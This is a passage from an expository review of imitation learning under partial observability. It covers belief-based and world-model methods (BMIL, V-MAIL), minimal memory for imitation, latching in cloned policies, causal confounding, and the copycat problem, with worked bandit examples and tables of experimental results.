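| Inverted double pendulum | 109 | 1351 | 8965 | 9103 | 9104 | 9300 |

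Ordinary GAIL succeeded when it received the full state, so its low scores here result from the missing velocities. Much of the improvement came from simply having memory. A recurrent policy trained on the imitation reward alone closed about three quarters of the gap between GAIL and BMIL on Walker, and matched BMIL on the pendulum.

The stacked-frames version received the current observation and the previous three. Four successive positions should nearly determine a velocity, yet this version did only slightly better on Walker and did worse on Half-cheetah. The velocity information was probably in the input, but training failed to make use of it.

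The benefit of BMIL's design is clearest in two harder variants, where the learner observes only velocities and has to work out positions by adding up movements over time. On Walker, BMIL scored 4199 and GAIL with a recurrent policy scored 1539. On the pendulum, they scored 6578 and 4988.

Gangwani and colleagues also trained a belief module separately from the policy, using only the error in predicting the next observation. This task-agnostic version did well on Half-cheetah and the four-legged Ant but poorly on Walker and Hopper, and the task-aware BMIL was consistently better. Removing BMIL's three prediction losses lowered returns on most tasks, so the best results came from combining the imitation and prediction signals.

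These scores are all returns, which don't measure safety directly. In Walker, a fall ends the episode and so reduces the return, but the researchers did not count falls. A score of 4038 could reflect an occasional early fall or a steady but slightly slower walk.

The set-up was also favourable because the demonstrations recorded the expert through the same reduced observations that the learner received, and in the main tasks a short history of positions reveals most of the missing information. This left little uncertainty for a belief to represent, and Gangwani and colleagues did not test whether the belief vector represented the uncertainty that remained.

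### Practising inside a learned model

Ten million practice steps is a lot for a physical robot, which can break itself or something else while it learns. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (V-MAIL) moves most of the practice into a learned model. A recurrent state-space model, like the one in the previous section, compresses camera images and past actions into a latent vector z and predicts how z changes after each action. The policy acts inside this model, and the discriminator compares the imagined vectors with those the model infers from the expert's recordings. The policy also acts occasionally in the real environment to collect new data for correcting the model.

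For the simpler case in which the agent sees the state, the researchers bound the resulting loss of return:

loss ≤ [R_max / (1 − γ)] · TV + α · R_max / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward in one step, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. TV is the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event) between the learner's behaviour in the model and the expert's in the real environment. α is the model's error, the largest total variation distance between its predicted distribution over next states and the true one.

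The second term grows quickly. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. An error of α = 0.001 adds 10 to the bound, and α = 0.01 adds 100, so the bound then guarantees nothing. The same α must also hold for every state and action, including those far from the training data. In one unfamiliar scenario in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model (a learned model of how the environment responds to actions) predicted that a robot would jump from the edge of a failure to a safe position. A policy trained in such a model could learn that the dangerous action was harmless.

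V-MAIL's theorem for POMDPs resembles the one for BMIL, but it also covers the actions taken in each latent state:

D(ρ_π(s, a), ρ_E(s, a)) ≤ D(ρ_π(z, a), ρ_E(z, a))

This is more useful because the return depends on which action the agent takes in which state. The theorem requires that z contain everything the history reveals about the state and that the expert's action reveal nothing more. The second condition excludes experts who act on the true state. The researchers call this assumption benign because no learner could be expected to match an expert who has more information.

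Many robotics projects, however, use experts that can see what is hidden from the learner. If the tiger expert could see through the doors, a learner that opened a door at random would match the expert's beliefs and actions perfectly and still meet the tiger half the time.

The experiments covered five tasks with camera images, and most comparisons used 10 demonstrations. V-MAIL came close to the expert's performance on four of them, including a car-racing game after about 200,000 steps and a robotic claw after fewer than 100,000. On the fifth task, rotating two balls in a simulated hand, V-MAIL made only some progress and every other method failed. Two competing methods without a model often learned quickly at first and then got worse.

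One comparison isolates the benefit of practising in the model by using the same kind of latent representation as V-MAIL but training the policy only on real experience. Learning was steadier than from raw images, but about 30% less sample-efficient than with V-MAIL.

The model also transferred to new tasks. After learning to stand and run, a simulated walker learned to walk from 10 demonstrations with no further practice in the environment, and it reached 92.7% of the expert's return. Behaviour cloning from the same demonstrations reached 26.8%. On a new rotation task for the claw, the model-based method reached 97.9% and behaviour cloning reached 8.3%. This could make learning safer, because the learner's mistakes on the new task happen only in the model, but the researchers measured return and did not count harmful events.

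### Should imitation shape the representation?

Unlike BMIL, V-MAIL trains its representation only by reconstructing images and predicting latent vectors. The imitation loss trains the policy and the discriminator, which use that representation. A representation trained by prediction alone gave mixed results in the BMIL experiments, while V-MAIL's worked well. The two studies used different models, inputs and tasks, so their results don't show which way of training the representation is better.

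Later work has taken both approaches. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2024) learns the dynamics entirely in the latent space instead of reconstructing images. It also learns a value function directly instead of alternating between a reward and a policy, which made training more stable. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) computes the reward from estimates of the expert's and the learner's distributions in the latent space. It trains the encoder, dynamics, value and reward models jointly, which is closer to BMIL's approach.

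*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) trains its representation separately from its discriminator. The encoder and dynamics model learn only to predict later latent vectors, with no information about the task. The discriminator works within that representation, so it can only use features that the learner's own experience supports. This guards against a reward based on details of the demonstrations that the learner has never encountered.

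A separately trained representation can also use data without expert actions. *Latent Diffusion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Xie, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) compresses images into a latent space and trains two modules there. A planner forecasts future latent states and can learn from demonstrations without recorded actions. A second module infers the actions that lead from one state to the next and can learn from imperfect behaviour. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) pretrains its latent space on a small set of random movements. The learner then reaches expert-level performance from one or a few expert episodes without actions, although this work does not address partial observability.

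For physical robots, *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation* (2025) trains a world model by imitation in simulation, where practice is easier, and then adjusts it with a small set of real demonstrations. Neither step requires a reward function.

### The least an imitator has to remember

A representation for imitation has to retain certain facts and can discard the rest, whichever loss trains it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out which facts it has to retain in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*.

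They first consider a single moment. Two latent states are equivalent if they produce the same observation and the expert chooses its action the same way in both. The resulting classes form what they call the behavioural quotient. To copy the current action, the learner needs to know only the class, G. Its memory must supply H(G | O), the average number of bits needed to identify the class once the observation O is known. If a hidden variable has 512 equally likely values but the expert distinguishes only four groups of equal size, the learner needs two bits instead of the nine that would identify the exact value.

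However, the current action alone does not determine what to remember. Suppose a robot sees two cues, one showing which side to grasp an object from and the other showing which slot to place it in, and then has to wait. Each cue has two possible values. Waiting is the same action in all four cases, so H(G | O) is zero. But if the robot discarded the cues, it could not grasp or place the object correctly later. It needs two bits until the grasp, one bit until the placement, and none afterwards.

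Future observations can reduce this requirement. If the slot will be displayed again just before placement, the robot doesn't have to remember it. Li and colleagues therefore compare histories by working backwards from the end of the episode. Two histories are compatible if they have the same current observation and behavioural class, and if every continuation possible after both leads to compatible histories. Compatible histories can be treated alike in memory. If two histories have no continuation in common, the next observation will distinguish them anyway.

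In many problems, compatible histories fall into separate classes, Γ. Li and colleagues prove that the minimum memory at each step is H(Γ | O) in these problems, and that one set of memory states achieves the minimum at every step. In other problems, a first history is compatible with a second and the second with a third, but the first and third conflict. The second can share a memory state with the first or the third, but not both. With three equally likely histories of this kind, the minimum is 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for keeping all three separate.

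The theory assumes the learner's history determines how the expert behaves, so it excludes experts with private information. It also concerns one given expert, so this memory supports only the decisions that expert made, whereas a belief state supports good decisions under any reward.

### What trained imitators kept

To measure what a network remembers, Li and colleagues built a policy whose only memory is one of 16 discrete codes, which it updates at each step. The code can hold at most four bits. They trained the policy with an imitation loss plus a small penalty on stored information. They called a run sufficient if its codes retained more than 90% of the required information at the steps that matter.

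In the simulated Task A, a robot arm identifies an object's mass early in the episode, then grasps the object and places it in a slot. The mass affects how the arm moves but never changes the expert's action, so the required memory during the grasp is zero. The researchers increased the number of possible masses from 4 to 512. They also trained versions that had to identify the mass from the same memory, with more codes available.

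| Possible masses | Bits stored, imitation | Success rate, imitation | Bits stored, imitation and identification | Success rate, imitation and identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 2.25 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 5.22 | 0.16 |
| 128 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 6.84 | 0.17 |
| 512 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 8.71 | 0.19 |

The imitator stored almost nothing about the mass, however many masses were possible, because the imitation loss did not reward retaining it. The penalty on stored information was not the main reason, since even without it the memory held only 0.10 bits during the grasp with 512 possible masses.

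Storage fell only partway in a second task, where a hidden variable had up to 512 values and the expert needed two bits of it for the grasp but only one for the placement. The codes held very close to two bits before the grasp and between 1.1 and 1.3 bits afterwards. In the waiting task, the sufficient codes also held two bits before the grasp and often kept more than the required one bit afterwards.

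A network can be hard to train even when it has little to remember. In a standard memory test, the learner sees a few bits, waits, and then has to report one of them. The required memory is the same for any delay. With two bits to remember, plain imitation succeeded in 7 of 8 runs at a delay of 10 steps, but in none of 8 at a delay of 100. Li and colleagues tried two training methods, and none of the 32 runs with two or three bits succeeded at the longer delay.

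The second training method also has the network predict, at each step, what the expert will do at a randomly chosen later time. This extra loss rewards keeping a cue in memory long before the cue affects an action. In most experiments, the loss fades out before training ends. On a version of the waiting task with camera images, the method raised the number of sufficient runs from 0 to 6 out of 8 and the success rate from 0.08 to 0.57.

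The plain imitators' behaviour gave little sign of failure until the moment of placement. In the camera version, they chose the correct grasping side at least 97% of the time, because they used that cue almost immediately. But 20 steps later, they chose the correct slot only 55% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

The small discrete memory accounts for part of the difficulty. In a maze where a cue at the start determines a turn 100 steps later, an ordinary GRU with 128 numbers in its memory solved the task in 7 of 8 runs, while the small discrete memory solved it in none. The advantage of Li and colleagues' design is that they can measure what it stores, and they do not claim that it is better than a larger network.

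In another experiment, a robot has to lift an object to learn its weight, put it down, wait, and then grasp it from the side that corresponds to the weight. With extra supervision, the compact policies remembered the weight in all 8 runs on the expert's recordings. When they controlled the arm themselves, they chose the correct side only 30% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. In the rollout that the researchers examined, the policy lifted the object badly, so the arm did not sag in the way that reveals the weight. When a scripted expert did the weighing and the policy took over afterwards, accuracy rose to 99%. The policy had copied the lift too imprecisely to learn the weight from it.

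### Facts the expert never used

A memory that is sufficient for copying may lack facts that matter for safety. In Task A, the expert acts the same way whether the object is light or heavy, so the imitator can copy it perfectly without remembering the mass. The imitator almost always succeeds, but its memory contains almost no information about the mass. Someone who wanted the robot to avoid carrying heavy objects over people could not rely on that memory.

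Imitation does not always erase such facts. Li and colleagues prove that a minimal memory contains nothing beyond the behavioural classes and what the observation reveals, but real networks are often not minimal. When the researchers kept the future-prediction loss until the end of training, the memory held about one extra bit after the grasp, part of which concerned the object's starting position. The facts required for a safety monitor that reads the policy's memory might therefore be there by luck, so the monitor's designers would have to test for each one separately.

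Experiments with safety filters show the harm that losing such information can do. A latent safety filter uses a world model's latent vector to decide whether a proposed action is safe, and substitutes a safer action if it isn't. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests such a filter on a real robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate, where the filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filter failed in 85% of trials with an ordinary camera alone, and in none of 20 trials with an infrared camera as well. These results measure harmful events directly, but the cause differs from that in Task A because an ordinary image shows little about temperature in the first place.

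The same experiment shows that high accuracy can hide the problem. A simple classifier using the ordinary camera's features labelled situations as safe or unsafe with 87% accuracy, but most situations were safe. The researchers estimated that these features supplied only 22% of the information needed to determine the label, compared with 80% for the infrared features. Kim and colleagues found that training with infrared data made a filter safer even when it had only the ordinary camera once deployed, although it also became more cautious.

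Missing information can lead to needless refusals instead of accidents. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies filters calibrated on known hazards so that they rarely accept an unsafe action. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent vector, the filter has to treat them alike, and a strict filter refuses both. Mootz and colleagues group similar latent vectors and actions into cells and measure the share of safe cases that fall in a cell with at least one hazard. If that share is 40%, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least 40% of safe actions to stop every recorded hazard. The calibration holds only if future hazards resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

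One study compared three ways of supplying safety information in a navigation task with camera images. The first trained a classifier on the planner's existing latent vector, the second added safety labels to the training of the world model, and the third trained a separate encoder on safety labels alone. At the same level of calibration, the separate encoder rejected the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

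Li and colleagues similarly found that the robot usually failed when one memory had to serve both copying and identification. In a test with 512 masses, all present in training, adding a second memory for identifying the mass raised the success rate from 0.23 to 0.96. The second memory held about six bits, and the policy's own memory still held almost nothing about the mass.

A separate encoder can recover information that the policy's encoder discarded, but not information that the sensors never captured. In Task A, a monitor that reads only the current observation during the grasp also can't recover the exact mass, because the robot identifies it only once, near the start of the episode. The monitor needs its own memory, trained to store the mass when the robot first measures it.

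## Why does a cloned policy treat its own mistakes as evidence?

A learner can remember everything it needs and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose human drivers hear the weather forecast and slow down when it predicts ice, even on roads where the ice is invisible. A policy cloned from their recordings gets no forecast, but its history includes the car's speed. In the recordings, fast driving is good evidence that the road has no ice, because the drivers had heard the forecast. The cloned policy applies the same inference to its own driving, so when the car is going fast, it infers that there is probably no ice and keeps going fast. This example comes from *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022).

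The result is latching, in which a learner repeats an early action because it treats its own past actions as if the expert had chosen them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the underlying error self-delusion. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, list reports of cloned driving policies that kept repeating a steering, braking or acceleration command. Some of these may be cases of the copycat problem, which has a different cause.

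### One factor too many

Swamy and colleagues study tasks with a hidden context c, such as the state of the road, that stays the same throughout an episode. The expert sees c and the learner doesn't. With enough data and a large enough network, a policy cloned from full histories approaches a weighted average of what the expert would do in each context:

π(a | h) = Σ_c p(c | h) · π_E(a | s, c)

Here h is the history, s is the current state apart from c, and π_E is the expert's policy. The weights p(c | h) are a belief about the context, and cloning learns the belief that is correct for the expert's recordings:

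p(c | h) ∝ p(c) · Πᵢ π_E(aᵢ | sᵢ, c) · P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

When the learner itself has chosen the actions, the correct belief is

p(c | h) ∝ p(c) · Πᵢ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

The two formulas differ only in the factor π_E(aᵢ | sᵢ, c), the probability that the expert would have taken action aᵢ in context c. It belongs in the first formula because the expert looked at c before acting. The learner acted without seeing c, so it can learn about the context only from the consequences of its action, not from having chosen it. The ordinary belief update for a POMDP likewise has no term for how likely the agent was to choose its action.

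Ortega and colleagues describe the same correction in causal terms. Someone else's action is evidence about whatever caused it, but one's own action is an intervention, written do(a), which cuts the link between the action and its usual causes. In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices picks a box at random, because it doesn't know which one holds the prize. Once it has picked, it predicts the prize with probability 1 instead of the correct one half, whichever box it chose, because the chosen box always held the prize in the recordings.

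The extra factor does no harm if the expert knows nothing that the learner lacks. In the tiger problem, the expert hears the same growls as the learner, so its decision to open a door adds nothing to what the growls reveal. The factor has the same value for every context and cancels out. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general condition: cloning can match the expert when the data contain no unobserved confounders (hidden variables that influence both the actions and their outcomes). Ortega and colleagues note that the effect can be negligible even with a hidden context if the observations are informative enough to reveal it.

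### Five arms and a bad first guess

A bandit problem shows how large the error can be. In the version used by Swamy and colleagues, one of five arms is correct for the whole episode. After each pull, the learner receives positive or negative feedback, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose the expert pulls the correct arm 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time.

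The learner pulls an arm at random and gets negative feedback. That feedback has probability 0.3 if the arm is correct and 0.7 if it isn't, so the correct belief in this arm is

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.10

The cloned learner also multiplies by the expert's action probabilities:

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.025) ≈ 0.79

The failure has raised the cloned learner's belief in the arm from 0.20 to 0.79. Each further failure on the same arm should multiply the odds of that arm against any other arm by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The learner also multiplies them by 0.9/0.025 = 36, so the odds instead grow by a factor of about 15.

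| Failed pulls of the same arm | Correct belief in the arm | Cloned learner's belief | Chance of pulling it again, correct belief | Chance of pulling it again, cloned learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

The learner is therefore dangerously overconfident. After three failures, it assigns almost all its probability to an arm that has a 2% chance of being correct, so a safeguard that called for help when the learner's confidence was low would not trigger.

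Ortega and colleagues ran a milder version, with an expert who pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the other arms 10% of the time. The best arm pays out on 75% of pulls and the rest on 25%. They show three runs of 20 rounds for each kind of belief. With the cloned belief, the agent pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20 in one run, settled mostly on a different wrong arm in another, and found the best arm in the third. With the correct belief, the agent tried several arms in every run and pulled the best one in at least four of the last five rounds.

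These runs used beliefs computed from known probabilities, as did the bandit experiments of Swamy and colleagues. Vuorio and colleagues checked whether a trained network makes the same mistake. They trained a recurrent network to clone the 60% expert, generating new recordings for every update to rule out a shortage of data as the cause. The network's choices closely matched those of the faulty formula, both on the expert's histories and on the network's own. Successful cloning therefore produces latching here, and a larger network or more recordings would only approximate the wrong belief more closely.

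### A sharp boundary

Swamy and colleagues varied the error rates of the expert and the feedback in the five-armed problem. For each combination, they ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps and compared the learner's final error rate with the expert's. The learner with the correct belief matched the expert except when the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so contained no information. The learner with the cloned belief succeeded in some ranges of error rates and failed in others, and a slight change in either rate could turn success into failure. When it failed, it typically picked an arm at random and stayed with it, which is right one time in five.

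The update rule explains why there is a boundary. A failed pull lowers the cloned learner's odds only if the feedback's odds of being right exceed the factor contributed by the expert's action. With feedback that is wrong 30% of the time, those odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, against a factor of 36. The feedback would have to be wrong less than about 2.7% of the time to win. If the expert erred half the time, the factor would be only 4, and feedback that was wrong less than 20% of the time would be enough. (Swamy and colleagues made their learners pull an unintended arm now and then, so the boundaries in their experiment need not fall at exactly these values.)

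A more reliable expert is therefore more dangerous to clone in this problem. Vuorio and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied how random the expert and the environment were. The cloned belief matched the expert only when the expert's behaviour was noisier than the environment's responses. This is a problem for anyone collecting demonstrations, because the usual advice is to find the most consistent expert available. The real error rates are also rarely known well enough to tell whether the expert is noisier than the environment.

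### Why practice corrects the belief

On-policy imitation removes the extra factor by changing the data. In DAgger, the expert labels the learner's own episodes, and here it can see the context when it labels them. When the learner's first pull is arm 3 and the feedback is negative, the expert's label is arm 3 in about 11% of these episodes. In the expert's own recordings, arm 3 follows a failed pull of arm 3 about 72% of the time. The learner sees the same history in both cases, but only the 11% figure is right for a learner that chose its first arm without seeing the context.

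Ortega and colleagues propose nearly the same procedure as DAgger, called counterfactual teaching. The learner predicts the expert's action, then samples an action of its own and carries that out. The loss is −ln of the probability the learner gave to the action the expert would have taken. DAgger was originally meant to cover unfamiliar situations, a benefit that shrinks as the learner's predictions improve. Ortega and colleagues instead use the procedure to address the error caused by a hidden context, which remains however good the predictions become.

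Swamy and colleagues turn this into guarantees about the average imitation gap, which is the expert's average reward per step minus the learner's. As episodes become endlessly long, the gap is at most

- H · ε_on for methods that query the expert, such as DAgger
- ε_rew for methods that match rewards, such as GAIL
- the sum of ε_off(t) over every step t for behaviour cloning

The first two errors, ε_on and ε_rew, are measured on the learner's own behaviour and include only the error that remains late in the episode. ε_on measures error in the learner's actions, and ε_rew measures the difference between its rewards and the expert's. The cloning error ε_off(t) combines mistakes on the expert's histories at step t with the uncertainty about the context that remains given the history. H limits how much reward the expert can lose in recovering from one arbitrary mistake, much like the factor u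 in the original DAgger bound.

Suppose the relevant error is 0.1 at each of the first 20 steps and zero afterwards. The on-policy bounds are then zero, while the cloning bound is 2. This cloning bound is uninformative, because rewards between −1 and 1 already limit the gap to 2.

The on-policy learner matches the expert under two main conditions. First, the context must be identifiable, meaning that a long enough history eventually reveals what matters about it, and some available policy must be able to use that history to reduce the late errors to zero. Second, mistakes must be recoverable, so that H stays finite. A context that keeps changing and leaves a trace for only one step fails the first condition, because remembering more does not help the learner estimate it.

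This advantage depends on hidden context. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that the apparent gap between cloning and interactive imitation disappears when the learner can accurately represent the expert's policy. A learner that can't see c can't represent a policy that depends on it, at least until the history reveals c.

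### Running at a hidden speed

Swamy and colleagues also tested trained networks on two simulated bodies. In HalfCheetah, the agent had to run at a target speed drawn at random for each episode. The expert saw the target, while the learner saw only whether its current speed was above or below it. In Ant, the target was invisible for the first 200 steps. The researchers trained policies with cloning and DAgger, using either the current state alone or a short history of five states and four actions as input.

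Access to history lowered the average return of the cloned policies on both bodies. It did not lower DAgger's, and with enough time the DAgger learner with history predicted the expert's actions better than the one without. In Ant, every method's errors fell once the target appeared, and the on-policy learners' errors fell most.

This fits the theory, but other explanations are possible. The cloned policies learned from 25 HalfCheetah demonstrations. DAgger started with the same 25 and collected another 180 episodes, so it had far more varied data even though both methods got the same amount of computation. Vuorio and colleagues later repeated the comparison with unlimited demonstrations and found that cloning did as well as DAgger. They suggest that the original difference may have come from ordinary distribution shift with too little data. In their experiments, cloning did worse only after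 they made the speed indicator random 20% of the time, which made the expert's smooth, predictable actions a better clue to the target than the indicator. The bandit results are much stronger evidence for latching than the original HalfCheetah result.

Vuorio and colleagues also found that the guarantee for reward-matching methods is hard to obtain in practice. GAIL did better than cloning but worse than their method on a simulated moon landing, and worse than cloning on HalfCheetah and Ant. In the bandit, it never converged to the expert's behaviour, because a policy that always chooses the same action can maximise GAIL's reward even when the expert's actions vary.

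### When the first mistake is the last

The guarantees concern average reward over a very long run, so a fixed number of early failures doesn't affect them. A car that hits ten pedestrians while working out the context and then drives perfectly forever has an average imitation gap of zero. Requiring mistakes to be recoverable also excludes the cases where safety matters most. If one error can ruin the rest of the episode, H, like u, grows with the episode's length, and the DAgger bound guarantees nothing. The reward-matching bound has no H, but after an irreversible error the learner's rewards stay below the expert's, so ε_rew never reaches zero.

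In the tiger problem, for example, DAgger can't help a learner whose expert can see what is behind the doors. The learner's belief is correct, but it still opens a door at random, and if the game ends there, it never gets to use what it learns. Vuorio and colleagues note that in recoverable tasks, a policy with the correct belief will eventually behave like the expert, but it may not identify the context as quickly as possible, because doing so may require deliberate exploration.

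The example Swamy and colleagues use to show that cloning can fail is also about irreversibility, but it has no hidden context. A learner walks along a cliff and steps off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error rate falls towards zero, but the chance that it is still on the cliff after t steps is also 1/(t + 1), or 1% after 99 steps. Once it falls, it earns no more reward. The example shows that a falling error rate is not enough when each error is irreversible. It is not evidence about latching, and an on-policy learner that fell off would be no better able to climb back.

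Training with DAgger is risky in these problems because it starts from the cloned policy, which latches. To learn to slow down on ice, the car needs data from drives in which it failed to slow down. A simulator makes these failures harmless, and on real roads a gate that hands control back to the expert can limit the danger, but both require an expert who knows the context and is available to label what the learner did.

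### Working from recordings alone

Correcting the belief without letting the learner act would be safer, but Ortega and colleagues explain why this is difficult. Suppose a recording shows the expert pulling arm 2, but the learner in training chooses arm 4. The recording does not show what would have happened next. Another recording might begin with arm 4, but the correct arm in that episode may have been different, so joining the two recordings would mix two contexts. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem, so solving it requires an assumption about the hidden variable.

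Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone are enough under one strong set of assumptions. The context must stay fixed within each recording, the recordings must be infinitely long and infinitely many, and each must include every action in every state infinitely often. An engineer could then estimate from each recording how the environment responds and what the expert does. As the learner acts, it gives more weight to recordings in which the environment responded as it has to the learner, ignores how likely the expert was to choose the learner's actions, and follows the weighted average of the experts' policies. This is a narrow exception to the claim by Swamy and colleagues that interaction is necessary. Experts who never err never show what the wrong actions do, so the theorem doesn't cover them, even though their recordings mislead a clone most.

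Their practical method relaxes these assumptions by letting the learner explore, without further help from the expert. An encoder learns to infer the context from the exploration data by predicting how the environment responds to each action. Because the exploring policy can't see the context, its actions carry no extra information about the context. The encoder then estimates the context in each of the expert's recordings, and ordinary cloning trains a policy that takes this estimate as an input. On three simulated control tasks, the method clearly outperformed plain cloning, and it matched DAgger on two and came close on the third. The researchers measured return, not crashes. The method also needs as much freedom to act in the environment as GAIL does. The researchers outline a fully offline version that replaces exploration with a dynamics model learned from the recordings, but they report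 no experiments with it.

*Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) describes a robot learner with a similar source of evidence. As it handles an object, the robot predicts how the object will respond and uses the prediction errors to update its estimate of properties such as an off-centre mass.

Other offline methods remove a different kind of confounding. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* addresses noise, such as wind, that affects both the recorded states and actions. If the noise fades after k steps, the history from k steps ago is unrelated to the current disturbance but still helps to predict the current state. The method, DML-IL, learns to generate the intervening k steps from that older history and trains the policy on the generated steps, which breaks the link between the noise and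 the action. With 40 recordings of 500 steps each, it outperformed cloning with and without history on simulated bodies whose target speed was hidden. It assumes that the noise is added to the action and that k, or an upper limit on it, is known. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) propose a test for finding a variable that can serve the same purpose as the older history. One version of their method uses a simulator, and another uses only recordings.

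However, DML-IL does not prevent latching. Its target policy is the expert's average action given the whole history, including past actions, which the policy treats as the expert's. Without noise, ordinary cloning from histories has the same target, so in the bandit DML-IL's target would contain the same factor of 36.

A third approach starts from a diagram of which variables influence which. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) uses such a diagram to determine whether imitation from confounded data is possible. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the idea to long tasks. In one of them, a four-legged robot crosses a maze with a compass that the wind disturbs, and the method uses the diagram to exclude the compass from the policy's input. In a large maze, the best learner using this method reached the goal in 59% of episodes,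 compared with 56% for the expert and 0% for all four methods that used the compass. The engineer has to supply the diagram, and the two new algorithms are not purely offline because they also practise in the environment. They correct for a misleading sensor rather than for the learner misreading its own actions.

Their training curves are still relevant to latching, because the methods that used the compass looked as good as the others, and sometimes better, until the wind changed. A latching policy also looks good if an engineer compares policies by how well they predict held-out recordings of the expert. The cloned belief will beat the correct one on that test, because an expert who has just had a failed pull repeats it 72% of the time. But latching does not depend on a change in conditions, so the engineer can expose it by letting the learner choose its own actions for a few episodes.

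## Why can more history make a cloned policy worse?

A policy that receives only a short window of recent observations loses any information from before that window. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* notes that this can include an object's off-centre mass, which a robot detected while lifting the object and needs to allow for in its next grasp.

A longer history window often makes a cloned policy worse, even though it is the obvious remedy for partial observability. Latching explains some of these cases, but only when the expert knows something hidden from the learner. Cloned policies can also get worse when the history contains everything they need.

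### The car that never starts

Suppose a car waits at a red light for a minute and then drives for a minute when the light turns green. At ten camera frames per second, the recording has 1,200 frames, and the expert changes its action once. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts the expert correctly on 1,199 of them, or 99.9%. But when this policy controls the car, it keeps braking at the light because its previous action was to brake, so the car never starts.

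Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) use a similar example in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* to explain what they call the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the history reveals what those actions were. The policy doesn't need an explicit record of its actions, because two successive frames can show whether the car has moved. With a single frame, it can't recover its previous action so easily and is more likely to learn to use the light.

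A policy that uses the light to predict when the expert starts will fit the expert's recordings slightly better than a copycat, so copying, unlike latching, is not the best possible fit. But the improvement is only one frame in 1,200, and training may not find it.

Ordinary overfitting would not explain the problem. An overfitted policy predicts badly on held-out recordings, but Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding history improved those predictions and lowered the return.

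### From causal confusion to copycats

By 2005, researchers working on an off-road robot had reported that a policy can perform worse with several frames than with one. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named the wider problem causal confusion, in which a cloned policy bases its actions on something that accompanies the expert's actions in the recordings but doesn't cause them. They induced it by adding the previous action to the learner's input. To fix it, they trained a policy that could work with many different subsets of the inputs, then found the right subset by running the policy in the environment or querying the expert.

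The same year, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues described the inertia problem in simulated driving. In their recordings, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary a moment later, so a cloned policy often failed to start the car again after it stopped.

Wen and colleagues then measured copying directly. They cloned policies for six simulated bodies, using joint positions from the current and previous time steps but no velocities. They also trained a small separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. For all six bodies, the network's error was lower on the clone's actions than on the expert's, by a factor of about 3 for Half-cheetah and 38 for Humanoid. Clones whose actions were unusually predictable also tended to get less reward. One walker kept its right knee extended until it fell, and some Half-cheetah agents never started to move.

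Even so, history raised the return on five of the six bodies. On Walker, the return rose from 363 to 592, still far below the expert's 2,428. So the copycat problem can limit the benefit of history without eliminating it.

To remove the shortcut, Wen and colleagues added an adversary, a network trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make this difficult. The adversary also receives the next action, so the policy has no reason to discard information that the two actions share. The full method, which also limits how much information the features carry, raised the return on Walker to 1,296. On Hopper, the adversary alone raised the return from 293 to 683, even though the error on held-out recordings became about ten times larger. Choosing between the two Hopper policies by that error would therefore have meant choosing the worse one.

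The adversary brought little improvement when the input was images. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, studied this case using a simulated car and 100 hours of recordings from Codevilla's group. Steering and acceleration barely changed in 69% of pairs of consecutive moments. In regular traffic, a policy given the current frame and six earlier ones completed 67 of 100 runs on average, versus 38 for a policy given only one frame. Many of the seven-frame policy's failures came from stopping for an obstacle and never restarting. In another case, the car drove through an intersection and failed to stop behind a vehicle. The same shortcut can cause a harmless delay or a crash, and the success count does not distinguish them.

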